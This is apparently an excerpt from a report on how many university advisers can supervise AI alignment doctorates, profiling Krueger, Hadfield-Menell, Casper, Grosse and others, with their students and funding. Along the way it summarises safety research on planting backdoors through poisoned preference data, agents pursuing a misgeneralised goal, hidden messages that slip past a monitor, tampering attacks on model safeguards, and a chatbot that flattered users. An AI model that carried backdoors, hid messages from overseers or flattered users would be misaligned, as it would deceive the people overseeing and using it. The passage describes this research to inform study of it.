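Kamath's best-known work concerns how to draw reliable conclusions from data that someone has tampered with. Suppose an adversary has replaced some of the records in a survey and a researcher wants the true average. Taking the median is a reasonable defence when each record is a single number, but when each contains thousands of numbers, small errors in each number can add up to a large one, and correcting for this can take impossibly long. NYU Courant's *Incoming Professor Gautam Kamath Receives 2026 EATCS Presburger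 Award* credits him with the first efficient methods that achieve the best possible guarantees in such cases. He has also linked this problem to differential privacy, which limits how much a result can reveal about any one person. The two are related because in both cases a few records should not change the result much.

A student could apply this to alignment, for example by asking whether someone could plant hidden behaviour in a model by slipping a few examples into its training data. Kamath would be well qualified to judge the mathematics of such a thesis. But he studies whether a procedure gives the right answer despite bad data, and a system could meet that standard while pursuing a goal nobody wanted. He therefore belongs only in the broad count, and provisionally, since he would also have to be willing to accept an alignment thesis. He already held a faculty post at the University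 of Waterloo before moving to NYU, so even the broad count shows no net increase from his move.

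## Cambridge and Montreal: a group whose adviser changed university

David Krueger, an alignment adviser, joined Cambridge as an assistant professor in 2021 and moved to the University of Montreal in 2024, according to his homepage. He had been a graduate student in Montreal from 2013 to 2021, partly under the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and an AI safety intern at DeepMind in 2018.

Krueger was already working on alignment when he got the job, whereas Bowman moved to it afterwards. In a profile for Cambridge's Computational and Biological Learning Lab, his part of the engineering department, he said he wanted to reduce the risk of human extinction from out-of-control AI. His interests included reward gaming (the same problem as reward hacking) and the alignment of large general-purpose models, so he belongs in the narrow count from the start. He had also published on how to make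 models work on data unlike their training data. This was an established machine learning subject, and it may have mattered as much to the people who hired him.

The group started with little equipment. It had fewer than two GPUs (the chips used to train models) per member, none of them state of the art, according to a funder's grant page titled *David Krueger*. In February 2021 the funder gave the group $200,000 for computing, hoping that a professor running a safety lab would produce a steady supply of new researchers.

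### The Cambridge students

At least seven people did doctorates with Krueger at Cambridge. One was Lauro Langosco, who led the group's experiments on agents that learn the wrong goal. The table covers the other six. A dash means the student's page names nobody.

| Doctoral student | Main subject | Co-supervisor | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usman Anwar | Monitoring a model's written reasoning | – | Open Philanthropy and Vitalik Buterin fellowships |
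| Dmitrii Krasheninnikov | What language models learn from their training data | Richard Turner | – |
| Stephen Chung | Agents that learn to plan | – | Harding scholarship |
| Bruno Mlodozeniec | How models represent structure in data | Richard Turner | Cambridge-Tübingen fellowship |
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | How deep learning works at large scale | Ferenc Huszár | Twitter scholarship |
| Shoaib Ahmed Siddiqui | Theory of deep learning; robustness | – | – |

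If seven is the full number, Krueger took about two new students a year, some of them jointly with another professor. CHAI, with several professors, took four to six a year at its peak.

Only Anwar and Krasheninnikov clearly wrote on alignment or close to it. Siddiqui's profile, in the Computational and Biological Learning Lab's *Shoaib Ahmed Siddiqui*, describes his contribution to alignment as "the myopic problem of robustness". Chung is the furthest from the subject. In *Dr Ming Hay Chung*, a page for the university's Harding scholars, Chung describes a thesis on training systems to plan without a hand-written planning algorithm, and calls this essential for general intelligence. Such work makes AI more capable, whatever it later contributes to safety. Chung then started Dualverse AI, a company that builds a simulated research world in which AI agents run experiments and publish papers.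 (The scholars' page puts the company after the PhD. On a personal homepage, Chung dates it to 2025 and is still a PhD candidate, so the two probably overlapped.)

Krasheninnikov had already worked with CHAI and was one of the two junior collaborators on Shah's paper about the vase. The later papers on Krasheninnikov's homepage include one on how language models may come to trust more reliable sources and one reporting that a model's internal activity records how recently it learned something. Krueger's arrival opened another place to do a doctorate for someone with alignment experience, the kind of person the supervision gap leaves out.

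The Future of Life Institute's *Usman Anwar*, a profile from its 2022 class of fellows, describes his early research on learning from people's behaviour which limits they observe. By 2026 Anwar was instead working on whether overseers can rely on the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. One of his papers proposes detecting hidden messages in a model's writing by testing whether the text helps its intended reader do a task more than it helps an outside monitor, instead of searching the text for anything odd.

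Anwar also led a survey with 41 co-authors that sets out 18 challenges in making language models safe and more than 200 specific research questions. The list is useful to students, and also to advisers such as a robustness professor who would accept an alignment thesis but doesn't know which problems are worth four years of work.

The group also trained people below doctoral level. Thomas Bush took a master's degree at Cambridge, worked as a research assistant in the group with Anwar and Chung, and then started a doctorate at Oxford. Together they studied a game-playing agent that nobody had programmed to plan, and found that it formed internal plans that controlled what it did next. Being able to read such plans could help people detect a system's bad intentions before it acts.

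### Shorter degrees and separate scholarships

A British doctorate usually takes three or four years, compared with about six in the United States. British students do much less coursework and begin research almost at once, which is one reason they have to agree on a topic with a supervisor (adviser) before they apply. An adviser who can supervise eight students at a time can take two new ones a year if each stays four years, but only four every three years if each stays six.

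The disadvantage is that students in Britain have less time to change their minds. Shah moved into alignment in the fourth year of a PhD at Berkeley, when a student in Britain would be writing up. Anwar changed topic too, but stayed in alignment and kept the same supervisor.

Funding differs more. An American offer normally includes funding, but a British one often does not, and the applicant has to win a separate scholarship from a research council, the university, a charity or a company. Some applicants have an offer and a willing supervisor but still can't enrol. It is hardest for overseas applicants, whose fees can be several times higher.

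One exception is Bush, whose doctorate is in one of Britain's centres for doctoral training, which admit and fund a group of students together and often let them choose a supervisor later.

The British arrangement suits a new professor without large grants. Four of the six students in the table brought money from outside the group, so Krueger did not have to raise anything like the $300,000 that a PhD student costs in the United States. Funders interested in AI safety paid for only one of the four, Anwar. General scholarships and a technology company paid for the others, so their work added to alignment research at no cost to its usual donors. But scholarship committees can veto a supervisor's choice of student, and most of them look for grades and publications and have no particular interest in alignment.

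### Agents that learn the wrong goal

Langosco's experiments concern goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Jack Koch, Lee Sharkey, Jacob Pfau and Krueger presented the work at a machine learning conference in 2022, according to *David Krueger*, a profile by CIFAR, the Canadian research organisation that now funds Krueger. Pfau later became Bowman's doctoral student at NYU.

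*What is David Krueger working on?* outlines an experiment in which the researchers used reward to train an agent to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. The cheese was in the top right of every training maze. An agent seeking the cheese would therefore have behaved the same as one heading for the top right corner and earned the same reward, so training could not favour the first over the second. When the researchers then put the cheese elsewhere, the agent went to the top right and ignored the cheese.

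The agent could still navigate skilfully, but it went to the wrong place. This is more worrying than bumping into walls, because the harm an agent can do this way grows with its skill. Bumping into walls would have been an ordinary and fairly harmless robustness failure. Bowman's example of the truthful model has the same structure as the agent's skilful navigation to the wrong place.

The experiment shows that this can happen, which researchers had previously argued about mostly in theory. It doesn't show how often this happens in systems that people use, because the researchers chose training mazes in which the two goals always coincided. Language model developers don't choose their data that way, but they also can't check it for every accidental coincidence.

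The obvious remedy is to move the cheese around during training, but that works only if someone has noticed the problem. Krueger's group later looked for a method that would work even if nobody had. Karim Abdel Sadek, a master's student at Amsterdam who interned in the lab, took this up as a project listed in the ERA Fellowship's *Our Fellows*. The bibliography *David Krueger* includes a July 2025 paper, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*.

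Regret here is the difference between the best possible score in a maze and the score the agent gets. A trainer who uses regret looks for the mazes where this difference is largest and gives the agent more practice in them. An agent that always heads for the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it is anywhere else, so it soon trains mostly on mazes with the cheese elsewhere. The trainer doesn't have to guess in advance what the agent has misunderstood, but must still be able to generate mazes that reveal the mistake and score them correctly. This is easy when the goal is cheese and hard for most things people want from an AI system.

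Mazes also suited a lab with few chips. Later work involving Krueger used much larger models. Mila, his present institute, lists one example, PoisonBench, in its profile *David Scott Krueger*. PoisonBench tests whether someone can plant bad behaviour in a language model by tampering with the human preference data used to train it. The researchers tried two kinds of attack on 21 models in eight scenarios. Larger models were not inherently more resistant. The planted behaviour sometimes appeared in response to triggers that were not in the tampered data, so testing only known triggers could miss some of the damage.

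### Government, Montreal and Evitable

In 2023, while he held the Cambridge post, Krueger was a research director on the founding team of what is now the UK government's AI Security Institute. He also initiated that year's one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI, which the Center for AI Safety published. His students therefore had a supervisor with a second job by about the group's third year, and from 2024 their supervisor was at another university.

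He is an assistant professor at Montreal and a core member of Mila, an AI institute whose members include professors from several Quebec universities. In 2025 he became a Canada CIFAR AI Chair and founded Evitable, a nonprofit that aims to organise the public against what it calls the reckless race to develop superintelligence. He took leave from the university for 2026 and, according to his homepage, is not currently accepting new students.

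In *AI is not inevitable*, Krueger explained why he founded it. He argued that nobody knows how fast AI will progress and that it is unreasonable to bet everyone's life on progress stalling. He thought the obstacles to stopping AI were political, not technical. Someone who believes this has good reason to put campaigning ahead of supervision, since a doctorate takes years and Krueger wrote that time seemed to be running out. But if he is wrong about the timing by a decade, the students he didn't take would have been useful for most of that decade.

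Evitable is a campaign group, so it offers doctoral students much less than Steinhardt's Transluce, which does technical research. Krueger asked for $1.5 million in *Evitable*, a proposal on the donation site Manifund. A month before the February 2026 deadline he had raised $5,182 there, though the organisation may have had other money. In the proposal, he named a professional publicist and a consultant among the people supporting him, and sought staff for communications and operations. Vennavally-Rao (2026) reports in *Human extinction ‘just a matter of time’ if AI slowdown doesn’t go* that by September he was telling Canadian television that slowing AI development would not be enough.

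Bowman and Krueger both took leave, Bowman to work for a company that builds the most capable models and Krueger to campaign against building them. Their reasons make no difference to a student looking for an adviser.

### What the move did to supply

None of the six students in the table appears to have followed Krueger to Montreal. Anwar was in his final year at Cambridge in 2026 and still named Krueger as his supervisor. Cambridge would normally require someone on its own staff to take formal responsibility for him, so he presumably has a second supervisor there. Krasheninnikov and Mlodozeniec also had Turner as a supervisor, and Rajkumar had Huszár, according to the lab's profile *Nitarshan Rajkumar*. Having a second supervisor mattered most for Mlodozeniec, who had most of his doctorate left when Krueger moved. He started in January 2023, according to the lab's profile *Bruno Mlodozeniec*.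 Siddiqui's profile dates from his first year and lists only Krueger.

Scholarships probably helped keep the students at Cambridge. A student funded by an adviser's grant may have to move with the adviser or find a new supervisor. But a Harding scholarship is for study at Cambridge, and a student halfway through a four-year degree would have little reason to give it up and start again in Canada.

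Future applicants lost more, since Krueger's group is not among the 11 research groups that the Computational and Biological Learning Lab now lists. The most plausible replacements are people who already worked with him. Turner co-supervised two of his students, and Adrian Weller co-authored a 2023 paper with him on the harms of increasingly agentic systems. Huszár is a professor of machine learning in another department, and his University of Cambridge profile lists among his interests when researchers can infer cause and effect from data. All three belong in the broad count. Samuel Albanie would have been a stronger candidate because he now works on scalable oversight, but he left an assistant professorship at Cambridge and does that work at Google DeepMind, according to *Samuel Albanie*. Cambridge's narrow count in machine learning has probably gone from one back to zero.

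Krueger's post at Montreal seems to be new rather than a vacancy he filled. His full title is Assistant Professor in Robust, Reasoning and Responsible AI, which matches the name of a research programme run by IVADO, a Montreal consortium, and he holds an IVADO professorship. Universities usually create such posts when they receive new funding. The move took him from Cambridge, where he was hard to replace, to a university that already had a senior colleague who shared his worries, Bengio, who has since founded the safety nonprofit LawZero.

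So far Montreal has gained little supervision from Krueger's move. An earlier version of his Mila profile listed a current doctoral student at the university, but it had a separate line for a principal supervisor, so Krueger may have been the co-supervisor. He arrived in 2024 and was on leave by January 2026, so he had time for only one or two rounds of admissions. Applicants for fall 2027 had to submit their supervision requests by December 1 (Mila, 2026). If he was still turning students away then, his next new student will probably start in 2028 at the earliest.

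## MIT: a new adviser whose student became a professor

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, one of the two CHAI graduates who became professors, finished his doctorate at Berkeley in summer 2021 and started at MIT that July. One of his first doctoral students, Stephen Casper, joined the Harvard faculty in 2026. In this case, it took about five years for a new alignment adviser to produce another.

Hadfield-Menell already had two degrees from MIT, according to MIT School of Engineering's *Dylan Hadfield-Menell*. At Berkeley he first worked on motion planning for robots, then moved to alignment under Russell, Dragan and Abbeel. MIT promoted him to associate professor from July 1, 2025, according to MIT EECS's *Department of EECS announces 2025 promotions and appointments*. The promotion did not include tenure. Jacob Andreas, who joined the same department in 2019, received tenure in July 2026, according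 to MIT EECS's *Department of EECS Announces 2026 Promotions*. At that pace, Hadfield-Menell's tenure decision would come in about 2028, before a student starting now could finish.

### Learning a goal that only the person knows

Developers usually give an AI system a measurable goal and an algorithm that pursues it. In a lab, a researcher who has chosen the wrong goal can notice and try again. Hadfield-Menell told Filan (2021) that this is harder outside the lab, where the behaviour often has to be right the first time. His dissertation, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), gives general conditions under which pursuing any fixed, incomplete description of what someone wants leads to arbitrarily large losses for that person. This happens because everything the person wants draws on the same resources, so the system can do better on what the description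 includes by taking resources from what it leaves out.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which he wrote with his three advisers, presents his alternative, a game between a person and a robot. In each round, both see the state of the world, act, and receive the same reward. The reward depends on what the person wants, described by a quantity θ that only the person knows. The robot therefore has a reason to learn θ and the person has a reason to teach it, without anyone programming either as a separate aim.

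In the older method, inverse reinforcement learning, the robot watches someone act and infers what reward they are pursuing. Hadfield-Menell's example for Filan was a robot that watches a person's morning routine. If it adopts the inferred reward as its own, it washes its own face and tries to drink coffee. A cooperative robot would have the coffee ready while the person washes. That fault is easy to fix, but the older method also assumes that people act as if nobody were watching. Someone who knows that a robot is learning from them might do better to act differently.

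The paper shows this with an example in which a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The person makes two items while the robot watches, then the robot makes either 50 of each item or 90 of one kind. If θ is 0.49, the person very slightly prefers staples, and will make two of them if they ignore the robot. A robot that expects people to behave this way learns only that θ is below 0.5, assumes the average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that they value the two equally.

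| The person makes | Value | The robot then makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 paperclip, 1 staple | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

The person gives up 0.02 now and gains 4.1 later. For any θ below 0.5, making two staples leads to a total of 92(1 − θ), while making one of each leads to 51. Making one of each is therefore better when θ is between 41/92, or about 0.446, and, by symmetry, 51/92. The robot's guess of 0.5 is still right on average for people in that range.

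The example proves that the usual assumption about human behaviour can be wrong, but here the error makes little difference. Averaged over all values of θ, teaching adds about 0.27 to a total of 69, because it doesn't help for almost nine in ten values. The paper also reports a simulation in which a person steers a robot around a grid where some areas are worth more than others, and the robot then acts alone. Across 500 random sets of preferences, the robot did significantly better after demonstrations designed to teach than after ones that earned the most reward. In the illustrated case, the ordinary demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while the teacher visited both good areas.

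Teaching works only if the robot interprets the lesson as the person meant it. In a later variant, Hadfield-Menell found that a person and robot who share a code can do as well as possible, but that the result can be arbitrarily bad if they use different codes. He told Filan that building current systems in this way would not meaningfully reduce existential risk, because they could not track their uncertainty about people's goals well enough. He valued these games mainly as a way to analyse what could go wrong and what a solution would need.

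### The Algorithmic Alignment Group

Hadfield-Menell's Algorithmic Alignment Group is part of CSAIL, MIT's computer science and AI laboratory. The group lists its subjects as value learning, incentives, recommendation, debugging and policy. He has also taught a seminar on AI alignment. He belongs in the narrow count from the day he arrived, as a new adviser rather than one hired from another faculty.

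Casper started in September 2021, two months after Hadfield-Menell. Rachel Ma started in 2023, according to her homepage. Phillip Christoffersen, who came from the University of Toronto, had joined the group by 2022, when he published a paper with Hadfield-Menell on using formal contracts to help AI agents cooperate. Haupt, Slocum and Yew also appear repeatedly as co-authors on the group's papers, but they may not be its doctoral students. These names are too few to establish how many doctoral students join each year.

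Ma's work continues the research that began with the 2016 paperclip example. She is first author of *Open-Universe Assistance Games* (2025) and of an earlier paper on inferring people's goals from open-ended conversation. In the 2016 example, the robot only had to estimate θ, a number between 0 and 1, but someone talking to a household robot could want almost anything.

Most of the group's work looks quite different. Algorithmic Alignment Group's *Research* lists 31 papers from 2022 to 2025, and Casper is an author of 20 of them. The 31 papers are mostly about finding and repairing faults inside neural networks, testing models by attacking them, and AI policy. One, on the limits of training models from human feedback, has more than 30 authors, including Dragan, Krueger and four of the younger researchers who worked with Krueger (Anwar, Krasheninnikov, Langosco and Pfau). A student of one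 alignment adviser could evidently get help from several others.

The known funding came from fellowships. Schmidt Sciences made Hadfield-Menell an early-career fellow in 2022 under the heading "Alignment", which it also used for Steinhardt a year later, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Dylan Hadfield-Menell*. SCAI's *Stephen Casper* (2025) notes that Casper had a Vitalik Buterin fellowship from the Future of Life Institute, and Ma has had an MIT Presidential Fellowship. As at Cambridge, fellowships reduced the amount a new professor had to raise. Hadfield-Menell's own doctorate had a wider mix of funders, including Open Philanthropy, OpenAI, the National Science Foundation and the US military's research agencies.

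### Casper's route to Harvard

Casper became interested in AI safety in 2018, after reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. By December 2020, as a Harvard senior, he had been writing papers and blog posts on deep learning for several years. He hoped to start graduate school the next year, and planned to work as a machine learning engineer for a few years if that failed, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Stephen M. Casper* (2020). He had done research at a Harvard lab and at CHAI before his doctorate, so he already knew the field when Hadfield-Menell became his adviser.

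He graduated in statistics in 2021 and went to MIT that September, as he recounts in *White-Box Adversarial Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Hadfield-Menell was his adviser, according to MIT CSAIL's page *Stephen Montes Casper*. His early work there included training an AI agent to defeat another agent whose internal state it could read. Such an attacker finds weaknesses that an ordinary opponent would miss, and the other agent can then train against it.

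His thesis applied similar thinking to language models. Developers often test a model by sending it prompts and reading its answers. This can miss a lot when the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download it and retrain it on harmful data. Casper studied "model tampering attacks", in which the tester alters the model's weights or internal signals to see whether it can be made to do something harmful. Developers can also train with these attacks to make the model's safeguards harder to remove.

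He was still a student on April 9, 2026, when he gave a talk on this subject, *Making Robust AI Safeguards Run Deep*. He finished that year and is now an assistant professor of public policy at the Harvard Kennedy School. The post is new and tenure-track, according to the podcast host Liron Shapira, who interviewed him before he started.

In that interview Casper said he would like to halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals. He supports a pause in AI development, and he worries more about a few companies gaining enormous power than about a system escaping everyone's control. On that view, a system that faithfully serves its creators could make things worse. He also pointed to several failures in 2025, including a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users to a dangerous degree, and argued that researchers had known how to prevent them since 2023 but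 the companies had not done so.

His objection is narrower than it sounds. MATS's *Stephen Casper* lists alignment training methods among the subjects he mentors, along with safeguards and AI governance. But his main subject is not alignment as Hadfield-Menell studies it, so he belongs in the broad count. He told Shapira that he already spends about half his time on governance and might leave technical research altogether if open models became much harder to tamper with. A student with a technical thesis would have to consider that before choosing him as an adviser.

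### Computer science doctorates from a policy school

Casper is also a faculty affiliate of Harvard's School of Engineering and Applied Sciences (SEAS), which runs the university's computer science doctorate. As an affiliate, he probably does not count as an ordinary faculty member for advising purposes. The school's *Advising Agreement 2025-2026* requires a primary adviser from SEAS unless the program's director of graduate studies approves an exception.

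Harvard SEAS's *PhD Research Advisors, Committees, and Meetings* (2019) sets out the conditions for an exception. The primary adviser must ordinarily be a member of the Harvard faculty, as Casper is. A computer science student must also have a co-adviser from the school's computer science faculty, who chairs the thesis committee, meets the student at least once a semester and signs the annual progress report. So Casper can be the primary adviser of a computer science PhD student, but only if a member of that faculty agrees to co-advise the student.

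Money and admissions are further obstacles. Under the 2019 rules, an adviser from outside the school pays the student's second-year tuition, which the school otherwise covers. Under the newer form, advisers in general pay salary, tuition and fees from June of the first year, so outsiders may now be at less of a disadvantage. But most students stay with the adviser they were assigned on admission, so an applicant who wants to work with Casper will probably need support from a computer science professor before arriving.

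The Kennedy School has its own doctorate in public policy, which would be a more natural source of students. One of its four tracks is science, technology and policy. According to Harvard Kennedy School's *Get to know our community standards, policies, and requirements*, students on that track take courses in political theory, the politics of technology, and analytical and empirical methods. The track's approved list has no machine learning course, though students can petition to take others. The track would suit a thesis on how governments should audit AI companies, but a student who wanted to make a model's safeguards resist retraining would be better off in computer science, with the extra adviser.

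### How long one adviser takes to produce another

Casper was appointed at Harvard five years after Hadfield-Menell arrived at MIT, and the interval could hardly have been shorter. Casper became Hadfield-Menell's student in the new adviser's first autumn, already had research experience, finished in about a year less than an American doctorate usually takes, and became a professor without doing a postdoc.

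The next step will take longer. Applications for fall 2027 entry to the public policy doctorate closed on December 1, 2026. A student who starts that fall will probably finish twelve years after Hadfield-Menell became a professor. Casper could shorten that by about a year by taking on someone already enrolled at Harvard.

Most students never become professors, which slows growth much more. At CHAI, two of the 13 graduates with known destinations had become professors. At that rate, an adviser who takes one student a year, each needing five years to finish, will have produced one new professor after about 11 years. Taking two students a year cuts this to about eight. The true rate could be higher, since 13 graduates are a small sample, but some of the new professors will turn to other subjects, as Casper partly has.

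Universities can add advisers much faster when an established professor changes subject, as Bowman did, or when they hire someone trained elsewhere, as Cambridge did with Krueger. But each such hire uses up some of the supply of people whom earlier advisers trained. Hadfield-Menell, Krueger, Steinhardt and Bowman all began their graduate work before 2019, and Casper is the first of these advisers to have done his whole doctorate after that year. The larger groups of students who began in the early 2020s are only now reaching the academic job market, so until about 2026 universities chose mainly among people who had entered alignment when hardly anyone supervised it.

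## Other universities: new centres and individual advisers

Few people trained in alignment were available to hire, so most other universities gained advisers from their existing professors. Some of these professors moved into alignment on their own, and others joined a centre or won a grant from a donor interested in AI safety. The newest centres seem to spend their money mainly on postdocs and events, which don't create PhD places.

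### Donor-funded centres

Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh has a centre called Conceptual Research on Safe AI (CoRe Safe AI), funded by Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. According to the centre's *Conceptual Research on Safe AI*, early safety work dealt either with the products of the day, such as self-driving cars, or with abstract agents that nobody had built. Researchers can now run experiments on real language models. The centre welcomes this but worries that people who study only today's systems will miss problems that arise in later ones, so it tries to anticipate those problems.

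A thesis of this kind would probably be hard to place in an ordinary machine learning group, which would expect experiments. But the only opening listed in CoRe Safe AI's *Connect* is for a postdoc. The centre may still support doctoral students, because they would apply to a department and a professor could pay them from the grant without advertising a position, though an applicant can't count on this.

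An older lab at Carnegie Mellon, the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL), did invite doctoral students. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcements* advertised a postdoc and encouraged prospective PhD students to apply to the computer science department. The lab had $500,000 from the Cooperative AI Foundation and $3 million from the Center on Emerging Risk Research. Its head, Vincent Conitzer, moved from Duke University in 2022, so Duke lost the adviser Carnegie Mellon gained.

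Conitzer studies what happens when AI systems with different goals meet. In the Future of Life Institute's *Vincent Conitzer*, he warns that they could end up in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does what is best for itself and both do badly. Suppose two agents get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting scores higher whatever the other agent does, so both defect and get 1 point instead of 3.

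He adds that developers can build AI agents to be fundamentally unlike human players. An agent might, for example, be able to show the other side its code. Take a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Two copies of it get 3 points each. If one side switches to a different program, its opponent defects and it gets 1 at most, so neither side gains by switching. (This simple version fails if the two programs differ by so much as a comma, so there is plenty left to research.)

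Each agent in this example may already do exactly what its user wants, so this is not an alignment problem in the usual sense, and Conitzer belongs in the broad count. But FOCAL has trained at least one safety researcher, Caspar Oesterheld. He was its assistant director while doing a PhD at Carnegie Mellon and now works at the nonprofit Redwood Research, according to MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld*. There he studies how well models reason about questions whose answers nobody can check.

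The AI+Human Objectives Initiative (AHOI) at the University of Texas at Austin brings together people from many departments. AHOI's *The AI+Human Objectives Initiative* lists 13 faculty members, only three of them in computer science. Four have posts in philosophy and two in linguistics. In November 2025 its leaders were the computer scientist Brad Knox, the philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald, according to *Cross-Cutting Themes*, a page from Good Systems, the university's programme on ethical AI.

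AHOI organises talks. Wolman (2025), in *Good Systems Scholar Refines Alignment Research to Ensure AI Better Reflects Human Values*, calls it a two-year initiative for dialogue between academics and the AI safety movement. It is part of the work funded by a Coefficient Giving grant. This is probably the grant of $885,000 over two years that Good Ventures describes as supporting safety research and field-building at Texas under Knox and the philosopher Christian Tarsney. At about $300,000 per student, the full grant would pay for just under three doctorates.

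Neither AHOI nor the funder mentions doctoral places. A two-year grant suits a postdoc or a series of talks, but a professor who admits a PhD student on it must find other funding for the remaining three or four years. This may be the main reason new centres advertise postdocs.

Texas has had government-funded doctoral fellowships in a related subject. Through UT Ethical AI, the National Science Foundation funded a stipend of $34,000 a year, tuition and health benefits for two years, and the university offered up to three more years of funding. Fellows could join projects on subjects such as smart cities or delivery robots, so most of their theses would probably fall outside alignment. The fellowship was open only to US citizens and permanent residents.

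Knox belongs in the narrow count by subject. He has spent most of his career on alignment, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Brad Knox*, and his dissertation at Texas was an early version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers now use to train language models. He studies the assumptions about psychology built into such methods. For example, a news feed designed to maximise clicks relies on the assumption that people click on what is most valuable to them. People also click because they are tempted or don't know what they will get, so the feed learns to serve things they later regret reading. To reduce this mismatch between assumptions and behaviour, Knox's team has proposed better models of how people form preferences and shown that people can learn to give feedback that fits an algorithm's assumptions.

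However, Knox is a research associate professor. Universities often pay research faculty from grants and may restrict their right to be a student's main adviser. An applicant would need to ask whether Knox can advise alone or needs a co-adviser, such as Peter Stone, another computer scientist in AHOI.

The word "safety" in a centre's name can also mislead. *Our People*, the staff page of the Stanford Center for AI Safety, lists three co-directors: Clark Barrett, Grace Gao and Mykel Kochenderfer. Two of them are professors of aeronautics and astronautics, and the centre's staff work on subjects such as checking that autonomous systems are safe. A student there could write a very good thesis on proving that an aircraft's software will avoid collisions, where everyone already agrees on what the software should do. The three directors belong in the broad count.

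### Senior professors who moved towards safety

After Bowman, Roger Grosse at the University of Toronto is the clearest example of an established professor who turned to alignment. When Gleave recommended him in 2020, he mostly studied how neural networks learn and how to make them learn faster and perform better on new data. Grosse now applies that knowledge to alignment, which he thinks may be the most important thing to work on.

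Among other things, he studies which training examples caused a model to do something surprising. In principle, a researcher could remove one example, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour changed. Retraining a large model for every example would be too expensive, so researchers instead estimate mathematically how the model would have changed. If a model threatens a user, a good estimate might show whether it was imitating stories about evil robots or had learned the behaviour from something less obvious. His years of work on how training works make him well qualified to supervise a thesis on this subject.

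Grosse also works on Anthropic's Alignment Science team. Bowman stopped taking students after he joined Anthropic, but Grosse still takes them. In September 2025 he announced in the University of Toronto's *Graduate Students* that he was taking new graduate students but no postdocs. Students apply through the computer science department in the fall, and interviews are in January. He is one of the few people in the narrow count who have publicly invited applications.

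David Duvenaud, whom Gleave also recommended, spent 2023–24 at Anthropic, where he led a team that tested models for misalignment. Since then he has worked mainly on what he calls "civilizational alignment", according to MATS's *David Duvenaud*. This means keeping states and institutions aligned with human interests once AI can do most of what people do. Even if every AI system obeyed its owner, governments and companies that no longer needed people's work might give much less weight to what people want. That would be a failure of institutions, so Duvenaud now belongs in the broad count, though he could still supervise a technical alignment thesis.

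The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Lie appointed Director of SRI* (2024) announced five-year chairs for both men from July 1, 2024. The institute, which studies technology and society, previously had one such chair. But both were already associate professors at Toronto, so the second chair didn't add an adviser. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Roger Grosse*, the organisation also made Grosse a senior fellow in 2024, again under the heading "Alignment". Sheila McIlraith, whose research includes alignment, is a third possible adviser at Toronto. She belongs in the broad count unless alignment turns out to be her main subject.

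Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon changed subject less than Grosse did. He has long worked on the safety and robustness of machine learning, and interest in that work grew when companies began selling language models to the public. Under a $10 million program that the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt established, Kolter is studying why an attack developed against one model often works on others, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety Science Program*. An attacker can therefore practise on a model that anyone can download, then use the result against a company's private one. A thesis on this would be more about security than about a model's goals, so Kolter belongs in the broad count.

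Kolter also has very little time. He has headed the university's Machine Learning Department since 2024, sits on OpenAI's board and chairs its safety and security committee. He co-founded the security company Gray Swan AI and is its chief technical adviser, and he has a role at the engineering firm Bosch. As department head, he may now do more for the supply of advisers by helping to hire them than by taking students.

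Carnegie Mellon also recently hired Andrea Bajcsy from CHAI. Bajcsy may well have more time for a student than Kolter. Bajcsy's thesis was on an alignment subject, which could justify inclusion in the narrow count, but a thesis alone doesn't show what someone works on now.

Boaz Barak at Harvard moved further. He is known for his work in theoretical computer science, especially cryptography and the study of which problems computers can solve efficiently, but more recently turned to the foundations of machine learning and AI safety. Since fall 2025 he has divided his time between Harvard and OpenAI. He lists four current students and writes that he isn't looking for more to advise alone, though he might co-advise. His funding comes mainly from the Simons Foundation, a Harvard institute and US government agencies, so his change of subject owes little to AI safety donors.

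Casper needs a co-adviser from Harvard's computer science faculty for any student in that subject. Barak might be able to fill that role if his part-time post allows it and the student's research topic interests him, but there is no sign yet that the two have arranged this. Until someone makes such an arrangement, both belong in the broad count, and neither is an easy choice for an applicant.

### What a course can and can't provide

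In fall 2025 Barak taught CS 2881R, Harvard's first course on AI safety. It was a graduate course of 13 lectures, with guest speakers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and two nonprofits, according to Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025). Roy Rinberg, the head teaching assistant, recalls in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* that 274 people filled in an interest form and about 65 took the course. Those who answered Harvard's evaluation gave it 4.43 out of 5, compared with 3.99 for the average course in the department, according to Harvard (2025).

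To get in, students had to reproduce a result on "emergent misalignment", in which training a model to do one narrow bad thing, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Later they reproduced one of five other papers with a small change of their own. For the final project, most worked in groups of two to four and wrote a paper of 5 to 10 pages. Two groups tried to identify which model they were talking to in as few questions as possible.

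This work trains students to do research, and Rinberg thinks universities are well placed to do more of it. Many safety papers show that a method worked once, and students can find the conditions under which it fails.

But a doctoral student needs someone to take responsibility for several years of research. Students on the course had about a month for the final project, with one required meeting with a teaching assistant. Each group could claim up to about $500 in expenses, a tiny fraction of what a doctorate costs. After the term ended, nobody at Harvard was obliged to keep supervising them, and Barak wasn't taking new students of his own.

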